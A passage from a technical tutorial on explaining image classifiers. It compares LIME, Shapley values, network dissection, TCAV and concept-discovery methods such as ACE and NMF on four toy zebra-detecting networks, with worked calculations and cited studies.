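Now take a photograph of a brown horse standing beside a striped deckchair on grass. The stripe detector fires on the chair and the shape detector on the horse, so s = h = g = 1 and all four networks score 5, although there is no zebra. With chair, horse and grass as three regions, the networks respond differently:

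| Network | Score as a function of the regions | Shapley values (chair, horse, grass) | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4·chair·horse + grass | (2, 2, 1) | (4p, 4p, 1) |
| B | 4·chair + grass | (4, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 1) |
| C | 4·horse + grass | (0, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| D | 4·chair·horse + grass | (2, 2, 1) | (4p, 4p, 1) |

The Shapley values for A are averages over the orders in which the regions can be added. Whichever of chair and horse comes first adds nothing, and the other then adds 4. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets ½·4 = 2. The grass always adds 1. Kernel SHAP gives the same values. With three regions, it weights each of the six partial masks by 1/3, and the best fit that also matches the scores of 0 with no regions and 5 with all three is (2, 2, 1).

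LIME's answer depends on the kernel width. If D is the Euclidean distance between masks, D² is simply the number of missing regions, so each missing region multiplies a mask's weight by e^(−1/σ²). Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, showed that drawing all masks with equal probability and weighting them this way amounts to keeping each region independently with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)).

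When regions are independent and the surrogate has an intercept β₀, the best coefficient for a region is the model's average output with that region on, minus its average output with the region off. With the chair on, A's average is 4p + p, because the horse and the grass are each present with probability p. With the chair off, the average is p, so the chair's coefficient is 4p. Likewise, the coefficient is 4p for the horse and 1 for the grass.

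A very wide kernel makes p almost 1/2 and the coefficients almost 2. The coefficients are 2.25 at σ = 2, 2.92 at σ = 1, and 4.000000 at σ = 0.25. The user chooses σ, and neither the network nor the photograph determines the right value. In effect, a wide kernel averages over images where the other object is often missing, while a narrow one measures what changes when a single region is removed from an otherwise complete image. Both measures are reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the coefficients alone which one LIME used.

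The surrogate's intercept is −4p², so it predicts 1 + 8p − 4p² for the full image, which is 4(1 − p)² below the true score. With a wide kernel, the coefficients look like Shapley values, but the surrogate predicts 4 instead of 5. With a narrow kernel, it predicts almost exactly 5, but its coefficients add up to almost 9 and it predicts almost −4 for an empty image, whose true score is 0. The narrow kernel's coefficients contain the same double credit that Grad-CAM gave to A's stripes and shape.

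The formula 4p applies only to one particular set-up. With the software's default cosine distance and width of 0.25, a fit to all eight masks without a penalty gives about 3.1 for the chair and the horse and 1.03 for the grass, which is a little more credit than the grass should get. Researchers also set the sampling by hand. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) keeps each region with probability 0.7, which would give 2.8 for network A if no further weighting were applied.

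LIME and SHAP differ more when a pattern spans more regions. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that when a detector responds only if k regions are all present, LIME with a wide kernel gives each region about 1/2^(k−1) of the effect. With three regions, each gets about a quarter, so the coefficients add up to only about three quarters of the effect. Shapley values would give each region a third.

This second photograph alone separates B and C from the other two networks. It also shows that network D depends on the horse, which Grad-CAM would miss.

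But we can't tell from the Shapley values (2, 2, 1) that chair and horse matter only together. A network that computed 2s + 2h + g would have the same values, although removing the chair would lower its output by 2 points and A's by 4. Running LIME at two widths can help distinguish them, because the additive network's coefficients for chair and horse would stay at 2 while A's would change.

A and D still can't be told apart, because they give the same score for every mask. Deep SHAP uses the network's internal units. With all detectors at 0 as the reference, it assigns 2 points to the drop in D's unit v from 1 to 0 and passes them on to the shape. But the user sees only the final (2, 2, 1), the same as for A, so the explanation doesn't show the blocking unit.

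### Kernel width and unstable results

According to *Green LIME* (2025), there is still no agreed way to set the kernel width, and a sensible choice would require knowing how strongly the model curves near the input, which is what the user is trying to find out. On a German dataset of credit applications, *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that a slight change of width could change LIME's coefficients considerably. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the width makes no difference for a linear model, so this sensitivity is a sign that the model is not linear.

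LIME's random sampling also makes its explanations unstable, so two runs on the same image can highlight different regions. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, counts this instability among the method's five main weaknesses. It arises partly because random masks rarely leave most of the image intact. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) explains that with more than a few dozen superpixels, nearly every mask removes about half of them. If the model no longer recognises anything in the masked images, its outputs are all much the same and the regression has little to fit.

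Tan and colleagues calculated how small LIME's sample weights can get with Euclidean distance, 20 superpixels and σ = 0.25. A mask that removes one superpixel has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one that removes half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about 2 random masks in 100,000 remove one superpixel or none. Because the weights are so small, the penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data and pushes every attribution towards 0.

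In experiments on 100 ImageNet photographs, the lists of top 20 superpixels from different runs had an overlap of only about 0.4 (shared entries divided by all entries), even with more than 2,000 masks. The proposed remedy is to draw masks with probability p from the start and drop the weights. This converges to the same result as LIME as the number of masks grows, but it gave stable results after 200 to 400 masks.

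The near-zero weights do not occur in every version of LIME. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, a mask with half its superpixels missing still has a weight of about 0.5. In either case, better sampling only makes LIME converge sooner, and its result for network A is still 4p.

### What a baseline commits one to

An attribution depends on what replaces the missing part. With a black baseline, it explains why the image scores higher than a black image, so a region that was already black receives no attribution, even if the model depends on its being black. Tan and colleagues mention blurred versions and average colours as other common choices, and each can give different attributions.

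In the zebra example, the attributions can depend on what replaces the removed body. Suppose LIME fills the body with plain grey along its exact outline. The stripes are gone, but a grey horse shape remains, so s = 0 and h = 1. Networks A, B and D still lose 4 points, and their attributions remain (4, 1). Network C loses nothing, so its attributions become (0, 1), on top of a starting score of 4 for the "empty" image. The earlier result of (4, 1) for all four networks depended on a baseline that also erased the outline. Inpainting may do that if it fills the gap with scenery rather than a horse's body.

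Most models cannot accept an input with missing parts, so Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as a conditional expectation, the model's average output over inputs that share the known parts S. This definition avoids choosing a single replacement for the missing parts, but the average is hard to compute, so they simplify it. They first assume that the parts are independent, so the missing ones can come from any other input. They then assume that the model is linear, so a single average input can replace all of those inputs. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) also lists independence as an assumption of Kernel SHAP.

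These simplifications change the question. Take network B, which uses stripes and ignores the shape, and suppose that half of the training images show a zebra and the other half show neither stripes nor a horse shape. Leaving out the grass, the Shapley values for a zebra are:

| What stands in for a missing property | Starting score | Stripes | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a baseline of 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
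| Its value in a random training image | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Its value in training images that match the known properties | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the shape gets a point even though B never uses it. A horse shape always comes with stripes in this data, so knowing the shape raises the expected score from 2 to 4. The conditional expectation therefore mixes facts about the data with facts about the model.

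The other two rows describe the model alone, but they require running it on combinations that never occurred in training, such as a horse shape without stripes. Masked photographs have the same weakness, discussed later under faithfulness. The first two rows are better for distinguishing what networks compute, since a null player in the network should get 0. The third may suit someone who wants to know which observations would help predict the score.

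### Concepts as inputs

LIME and Kernel SHAP use only masks and the model's outputs, so the parts they score don't have to be image regions. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the label, because the colour is everywhere in the image. A part defined as "sepia tone" could explain it.

The same change solves much of the zebra problem. If the three parts are stripes, shape and grass, the original zebra photograph gives Shapley values of (2, 2, 1) for A and D, (4, 0, 1) for B and (0, 4, 1) for C, so a deckchair image isn't needed. The grey silhouette had the same effect by accident, because it removed the stripes and left the shape.

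Step 3 of the algorithm is the difficult one because it needs a real input for every mask. Deleting a region is easy, but producing the same zebra without stripes, or stripes in the same place without a horse shape, requires a model that has learned what stripes and horses look like. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses one model to extract the concepts from the input and a large generative model to rewrite the input so that chosen concepts are present or absent. LIME or Kernel SHAP then runs unchanged on the results.

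They tested whether the generated inputs followed the instructions. For images, an object detector confirmed the requested change in 98.1% of cases, and the average over text and images was 96.8%. The concepts in the images were whole objects, such as a child in a street scene, so removing one is closer to deleting a region than to removing a zebra's stripes. The detector checked only that the right objects were present, so the generative model may have changed something else that the classifier responds to. The effect of any such change would be attributed to the concept.

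Another option is to switch off activations inside the network, for example by setting s to 0. SHAP's *Image examples* include tutorials on explaining an intermediate layer of VGG-16. Switching off activations requires access to the network, and someone still has to establish that a given activation stands for stripes. Some concept-based methods find concepts in this way and then compute Shapley values over them.

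LIME and Kernel SHAP are therefore model-agnostic, including when they are applied to concepts. But the concepts and the means of removing them must come from elsewhere, and an error in either becomes part of the explanation.

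## Network dissection: what a unit responds to

Network dissection starts from a unit, usually one channel of a convolutional layer, rather than from a prediction as Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP do. It looks for a concept that the unit responds to across thousands of images, without using class scores.

### Matching units to labels

The method needs images in which someone has already marked a wide range of concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged five existing collections into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, while those for textures and scenes apply to the whole image. The procedure then treats each unit as a tool for outlining concepts:

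1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every location.
2. Choose a threshold for the unit that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that the unit and the concept share, and divide by the pixels that at least one of them covers. This is the intersection over union (IoU).
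5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

Both counts in step 4 run over the whole data set. If M_k(x) is the area that unit k marks in image x and L_c(x) is the area of concept c, then

IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

Suppose there are only two images. In the first, the unit marks 40 pixels, the concept covers 50 and they share 30, so together they cover 60. In the second, the unit marks 20 and the concept covers 10, with no overlap, so together they cover 30. The IoU over both images is 30/90 = 0.33. Averaging the two images' ratios, 0.5 and 0, would give 0.25. Summing the pixels first gives more weight to images where the unit or the concept covers a large area.

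The cut-off of 0.04 is very loose. If a unit and a concept each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77 of them, so 92% of the pixels the unit marks can lie outside the concept. But a much stricter cut-off would reject good detectors, because step 2 limits the score. A unit marks about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a concept covers 10% of them, even a unit that marks only pixels inside the concept scores about 0.05. By chance, a unit and a concept that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025. An IoU just above 0.04 is therefore decent evidence that the unit and the concept are associated, but it is poor evidence that the concept describes what the unit responds to.

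A unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure with a top-1% threshold and a segmentation model in place of human labels. One unit in a scene classifier matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%, but its peak activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%).

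The label describes only the unit's strongest responses. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give the example of two units that match "painting" and "horse", respectively, at the usual threshold, but both match "brown" best at a looser one.

People agree with many of the automatic labels, but not all. Bau and colleagues showed online workers the 15 images that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units that people could interpret, which were 194 of 256 in the last layer.

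### Rotating the units

There would be little point in labelling single units if random mixtures of units matched concepts just as often. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They applied a random rotation, which replaces the 256 activations at each location with 256 mixtures of them. A later layer can undo the rotation, so the network can still make exactly the same predictions. But the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did.

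Zhou, Bau and colleagues also retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so a network's accuracy is a poor indicator of how interpretable its units are.

The experiment also shows that network dissection can assign different labels to the units of two networks that make the same prediction on every image. This counts against the method only if networks that make the same predictions must also use the same reasoning, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

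### Encoded is not the same as used

A label describes what a unit encodes, meaning what someone could read off its activations. Later layers may not use the unit, as is the case with network C's stripe detector. Lee and colleagues warn that a classifier trained to detect a concept in a layer's activations may similarly pick up a correlation that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses a unit, researchers usually set the unit to 0 and measure what the network can no longer do.

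In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. The experiment was a reply to Morcos and colleagues, who had found that units selective for one class matter little to overall accuracy and had warned that studying them could mislead. Both findings can be true because a large loss in a few classes barely changes an average over 365.

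The same researchers tried to use each unit's IoU with every Broden concept to predict which class removing that unit would hurt most. On two held-out networks, the prediction was right for 38.67% of units, which is far better than guessing but not accurate enough to replace actually removing the unit.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without these 4 of the layer's 512 units, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 units left, ski-resort accuracy was 77.7%.

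These are strong results, but the researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them caused and looked at the labels afterwards. A unit with a sensible label may still contribute nothing to the class in question.

### Concepts spread over several units

Dissection assumes that one unit stands for one concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) dropped this assumption in *Net2Vec*. For each concept, they learned one weight per unit and outlined the concept using the sum of the weighted, thresholded activation maps. In AlexNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the last.

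Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because a single unit is a combination in which every other weight is 0, so a combination should only lose when training goes wrong. Fong and Vedaldi traced most of the losses to rare concepts and very small objects. The size of the gains is more informative, since for some colours the combination scored up to four times as high as a single unit. Performance at recognising whether a concept is present levelled off at around 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories.

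This fits with the rotation experiment, which compared units only with random mixtures. Single units match concepts better than random mixtures do, and learned mixtures do better still. The weights for a concept also form a direction in the layer's activation space. TCAV, discussed in the next section, starts from such a direction.

### Richer descriptions

A fixed list of concepts may not contain the one a unit responds to. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still scored explanations by IoU but allowed formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with single concepts, then repeatedly extends the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten best results. On a ResNet-18 scene classifier, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

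One unit was labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, just enough to pass the usual cut-off. The longer formula, which included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, had an IoU of 0.17. The original label covered only a small part of what the unit detects. But a mean IoU of 0.099 still leaves most of the units' behaviour unexplained, and some improvement is inevitable when the search includes so many more formulas.

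Later work changed what the formulas describe and how to search for them. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) scores formulas on activations between two thresholds, so it can also describe a unit's weaker responses. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) changes the search because keeping only ten candidates at a time can miss the best formula. Both still depend on labelled masks. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating unit descriptions, lists this dependence as a limitation of network dissection and of Mu and Andreas's method.

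MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes free text instead. Human annotators described what the highlighted regions had in common for about 20,000 units, with 15 images per unit and three annotators each. A captioning model learned from these to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for a unit's regions E. A language model estimated p(d), how common the description is for any unit. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

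log p(d | E) − 0.2·log p(d).

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any unit. On four networks held out of training, MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than dissection labels were, with similarity scores of 0.31 to 0.38 compared with 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN also made some odd mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

Mu and Andreas's formulas scored only 0.01 to 0.03 on the same test, although they fit activations better than single labels do. A smaller vocabulary partly explains the low scores, but they also suggest that matching human wording is separate from matching the unit's activations, much as plausibility is separate from faithfulness.

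*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no labelled concepts. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts that gives a matching image and text similar lists of numbers. The method first computes how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a collection. It then records the unit's average activation on each image and chooses the word whose scores across the images are most similar to those activations.

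Such descriptions are hard to check because nobody knows the correct one for a hidden unit. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the final layer, where each unit's correct label is the name of its class. With Broden's concepts as the candidates, CLIP-Dissect named 58.05% of the units correctly and network dissection 43.82%. In a second test, on 500 random units, the descriptions matched well for an average of 65.5%. Units in the final layer least need a label, though, so the first test is only indirect evidence about hidden layers.

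A description can also fit a unit's top 15 images perfectly and still poorly predict when the unit fires. Fong and Vedaldi found that even the best single unit for "dog" marked nothing correctly in many images of dogs.

### Units with several meanings

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to unrelated concepts. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random units by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. This percentage depends on what an inspector considers related. For example, one unit had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and all three objects have vertical rails, a concept missing from Broden.

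Polysemantic units likely arise because a network needs more concepts than it has units. Fong and Vedaldi use this argument to support analyzing combinations of units. A common hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store many features as overlapping combinations of units. Sparse autoencoders, also discussed in the next section, are meant to separate these features.

When network dissection gives a unit a single label, it hides anything else the unit responds to. A unit that responds to both stripes and piano keys may easily pass the cut-off for the label "striped". Removing the unit would then harm the recognition of pianos as well as zebras, and the label would not explain the effect on pianos.

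### The units of networks A to D

In all four networks, the three detectors would get labels such as "striped", "horse" and "grass". Each label is correct, even for B's "horse" unit, which B never uses. Setting units to 0 shows which ones the zebra score depends on:

| Image | Unit set to 0 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grass | None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Zebra on grass | Stripes | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
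| Zebra on grass | Horse shape | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A and D also have units after the last convolutional layer. These output one number per image instead of a map, so the IoU has to count images instead of pixels, and a unit is "on" when its output is above 0. A's unit ReLU(s + h − 1) and D's unit ReLU(s − v) both fire when an image contains stripes and a horse shape. In most photo collections those images are nearly all zebras, so network dissection would label both units "zebra". The label isn't quite right, because both also fire for the brown horse beside a striped deckchair. The formula "striped AND horse" would be exact, but it would be the same for both units.

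D's blocking unit v fires whenever there is no horse shape. No ordinary label means that, but network dissection might still give v one. If 5% of the images contain a horse shape, v fires on the other 95%. A concept such as "wall" could appear in 38% of the images, and never with a horse shape. Its IoU with v would then be 38/95 = 0.4, ten times the cut-off.

Mu and Andreas's definition allows "NOT horse", which fits v perfectly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* allows a negation only after a positive concept, as in "water AND NOT blue", so it would miss "NOT horse".

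If "NOT horse" is an available label, dissection can reveal a blocking unit that only D has, whereas Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP could not. But the list of labels doesn't show what the unit is connected to or that it blocks anything. Setting v to 0 raises D's score from 1 to 5 on the striped deckchair but changes nothing on the zebra photograph, where v is already 0.

### From labels to a single decision

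Dissection alone cannot explain why a particular photograph scored 5. An explanation also requires knowing how active each unit is on that photograph and how much that activation contributes to the score.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues used unit labels to explain individual predictions of a linear classifier trained on a network's last activations. The classifier's score for a class is Σ_n w_n x_n, where x_n is the total activation of unit n and w_n is its weight for that class. They ranked the units by w_n x_n and showed the labels of the top ones and where in the image they responded. For a photograph classified as "fishing", the labels were person, tree, river and water. In a gardening photograph misclassified as "cutting vegetables", a top unit labelled "table" had responded to the ground.

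For networks B and C, the products for stripes, horse shape and grass equal the Shapley values with concepts as inputs. In A and D, the units that feed the score directly are "zebra" and "grass", with products of 4 and 1. Their sum is correct, but the only explanation it gives for a high zebra score is that a zebra unit fired. A fuller explanation would also have to explain that unit, using the earlier units and the weights and signs of their connections to it.

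## Concepts as directions: TCAV and automatic concept discovery

A layer with 512 channels describes each location in an image with 512 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space, which has 512 axes. A weighted combination of channels, such as the one Fong and Vedaldi learned for each concept, is a direction in that space. If a direction stands for "striped", moving along it makes the activations more like those of striped things.

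Concept-based methods explain class scores in terms of directions in a network's activations. In TCAV, a person chooses the concepts beforehand and supplies examples of them. Other methods search the activations for recurring directions, and a person then has to work out what each one means.

### TCAV step by step

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To measure how sensitive a classifier's zebra score is to stripes, the procedure is:

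1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images. Sometimes 30 examples of the concept are enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer as a list of numbers for each image.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The result is a flat boundary with striped images mostly on one side.
4. Take the vector v of length 1 that stands at right angles to this boundary and points to the striped side. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
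5. For each photograph x labelled "zebra", compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇F(a(x)) · v. Here a(x) is the list of activations and F is the rest of the network, from this layer to the class score. S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move towards "striped".
6. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of the zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5.

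Step 7 is necessary because any set of images produces a CAV, even a meaningless one. The CAV of a meaningless set should point in a different direction each time it is trained, so its scores should not lean consistently to one side of 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, for example, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test rejected it. The test only checks consistency, so with 500 runs, even an average score slightly above 0.5 could pass.

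A CAV captures whatever sets the examples apart, which may not be what the user had in mind. To check this, Kim and colleagues sorted images by their similarity to a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first. The user can replace the random images with examples of related concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures. This "relative" CAV separates stripes from other patterns instead of from images in general.

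### Evidence for TCAV

Kim and colleagues tested two standard classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception-V3, and found that red mattered for classifying fire engines, stripes for zebras, and the concept "female" for aprons. None of these concepts was among the networks' labels. A heatmap of one apron photograph could not have revealed a pattern across the whole class.

A more controlled test used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each image. The researchers trained four networks, each with a different rate of wrong captions. They tested the networks on images without captions, which showed roughly how much each one relied on the picture. TCAV scores agreed with these results. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable.

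Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps from two of these networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a poor result because the picture and the caption are in different places, and heatmaps should be best at showing location. But the study covered only two gradient-based methods, and it compared people's interpretations of heatmaps with TCAV scores that nobody had to interpret.

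TCAV helped explain an error in a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and TCAV gave a type of aneurysm that indicates moderate disease a fairly high score for the "mild" grade.

### What the TCAV score leaves out

Suppose network A is given ten photographs labelled "zebra" and, for this example, its detectors can return values between 0 and 1. In eight photographs the animal is clear, and s = h = 1. In the other two it is faint, with s = 0.5 and h = 0.2. Suppose also that training has found the exact directions, so the CAV for stripes is the s axis.

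On the clear photographs, the derivative for stripes is 4. On the faint ones, s + h − 1 = −0.3, so the ReLU returns 0 and a slight increase in s changes nothing. The derivative for stripes is positive on eight of the ten photographs, so stripes score 0.8. The derivative for grass is 1 on all ten, so grass scores 1.0.

Grass therefore ranks above stripes, although it adds only 1 of the 5 points that a clear zebra on grass receives. This happens because the TCAV score counts positive derivatives and ignores their size. Grass would score 1.0 even if none of the ten photographs contained any, because the derivative measures how a little more grass would change the output. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could also use the size. The average derivative is 3.2 for stripes and 1 for grass, which puts them in the right order.

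The same ten photographs give these TCAV scores for the four networks:

| Network | Stripes | Horse shape | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |

The horse shape scores 0 both in D, which depends on it, and in B, which does not use it. A concept that lowered the zebra score on every photograph would also score 0, so a score of 0 can mean either no effect or a negative one.

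A small error in the CAV can also change the TCAV score greatly. Suppose the CAV for the horse shape in network B leans slightly towards stripes, making it (0.1, 0.995, 0) instead of (0, 1, 0). The derivative is then 0.4 on every photograph, and the TCAV score jumps from 0 to 1.0. If the lean varies at random between runs, the significance test can detect it. But if the examples of one concept often contain another, all the runs can share the same lean, which will pass the test (the effect of the chosen examples is discussed further under faithfulness).

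In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) object that TCAV assumes a roughly linear relationship between concepts and output. Their counterexample is "exclusive or", which returns 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. It can be written as c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, whose derivative with respect to c₁ is 1 − 2c₂. This derivative is +1 when c₂ is absent and −1 when it is present. If the images of the class divide evenly between the two cases, c₁ scores exactly 0.5, which counts as no effect in the significance test, even though changing c₁ while c₂ stays fixed always changes the output.

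### Derivatives and deletion on the four networks

Using the size of the derivative corrects the ranking of grass, but it does not help with the horse shape in D. The alternative is deletion, which sets a concept to 0 and records how far the class score falls. For a clear zebra on grass, the values for stripes, shape and grass are:

| Network | Derivative | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4, 1) | (4, 4, 1) |
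| B | (4, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 1) |
| C | (0, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| D | (4, 0, 1) | (4, 4, 1) |

Derivatives confuse B with D, and deletion confuses A with D. Both measures identify C.

The derivative misses the shape in D because the blocking unit v is off on the zebra photograph and would respond only if h fell below 0.5. Deletion lowers h below 0.5. Derivatives generally have this weakness with blocking units, because the units that could have blocked the answer are usually off on images that the network classifies correctly.

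Together, the two measures separate all four networks, since only D has both a derivative of 0 for the shape and a deletion effect of 4. But this combination only shows that the effect of the shape has levelled off, not that the network has a blocking unit. For example, a network with a unit w = min(1, 2h) and the score 4·ReLU(s + w − 1) + g has no blocking unit, but it computes exactly the same function as D because w equals 1 − v. No measurement of how the score depends on s, h and g could distinguish the two networks.

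Kůr and colleagues prove when such measures must agree. They consider deletion, insertion (adding one concept to an otherwise empty input), and the derivative multiplied by the strength of the concept. All three are equal if the rest of the network is a weighted sum of the concepts plus a constant, and their values then add up to the score. This holds for B and C. For A and D, insertion gives (0, 0, 1), because neither stripes alone nor the shape alone adds anything to the score. The deletion values add up to 9 and the insertion values to 1, while the true score is 5. The Shapley values of (2, 2, 1) are the average of the deletion and insertion values.

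For networks that are not simple sums, Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on how far the attributions can fall short of adding up. But their proof requires derivatives that change gradually, and a ReLU's derivative jumps at its corner, so the limit does not apply to A or D.

### Discovering concepts by factorising activations

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, regard this as a serious limit because the number of possible concepts is endless and people may choose the wrong ones. They and others have tried to extract concepts from the network's activations.

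Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several of these methods solve versions of one problem. Let X be a table of activations, with a row for each piece of an image and a column for each channel. The task is to find a table V of concept directions and a table U of concept strengths that make

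‖X − UV‖²

as small as possible. Each row of X is then approximately a sum of concepts, each multiplied by its strength in that piece. The methods differ in what they allow U and V to contain.

For example, suppose a layer has three channels, and stripes produce the activations (2, 1, 0) while grass produces (0, 1, 3). A piece of image with strong stripes and some grass might have the activations

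(4, 3, 3) = 2·(2, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 1, 3).

- k-means clustering allows only one concept per piece, always at strength 1. The closest concept here is stripes, so the grass disappears from the description.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions at right angles to each other. The directions for stripes and grass are not at right angles, so PCA cannot return both. It can also subtract concepts, which is hard to interpret.
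- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both tables but allows any angle. It can return the decomposition above.
- Sparse autoencoders allow many more directions than there are channels, but only a few can be active in any one piece.

PCA also looks for variation, so it may miss a concept that is present in every image of a class, such as the head in photographs of dogs. It still had the lowest reconstruction error on the last layer of ResNet-50, at 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and k-means at 0.66. But its concepts changed the most between subsets of the images, by 0.38 on a scale where 0 means no change, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as the compromise.

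### ACE: clusters of image segments

ACE (automated concept-based explanation), introduced by Ghorbani and colleagues, finds concepts by clustering image segments. It starts with 50 images of a class and segments each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It stretches each segment to the network's input size, with grey padding, and runs it through the network. It then uses k-means to sort the segments into 25 clusters by their activations, keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and drops clusters that come from only a few images. Each remaining cluster is a concept, and its importance is its TCAV score.

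A person learns what the concept is by looking at the segments. ACE's clusters look coherent, but people agree less on what to call them. Thirty participants had to find the odd one out among six images, five of which showed the same concept. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. When participants described a concept in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

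Some of the concepts were surprising. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, Inception-V3 still classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. A collage of zebra skin has no horse outline, so the real network behaved more like B than A on this test.

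Most criticism of ACE concerns its segments. Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, point out that the segmentation algorithm groups pixels without using the network, so ACE explains regions of the image rather than the network's own concepts. They add that a network trained on whole scenes probably responds abnormally to an enlarged segment surrounded by grey. The concepts could then partly reflect the network's behaviour on inputs it never normally receives.

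Their own method clusters activations from the unmodified images instead. It can also replace the classifier's last step by predicting the class whose clusters cover most of the image. On photographs of 200 bird species, this reduced accuracy from 79.1% to 75.2% when the clusters came from the final block of the network, and to 52.8% when they combined the last three blocks. The earlier blocks made the maps more detailed but the classes harder to separate.

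"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" acknowledges other weaknesses in ACE. The method can return near-duplicates, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts, and it can find only concepts that are patches of pixels. Occasionally a cluster makes no sense to people, although no such cluster was among the five most important concepts of a class.

### ICE and CRAFT: concepts that add up

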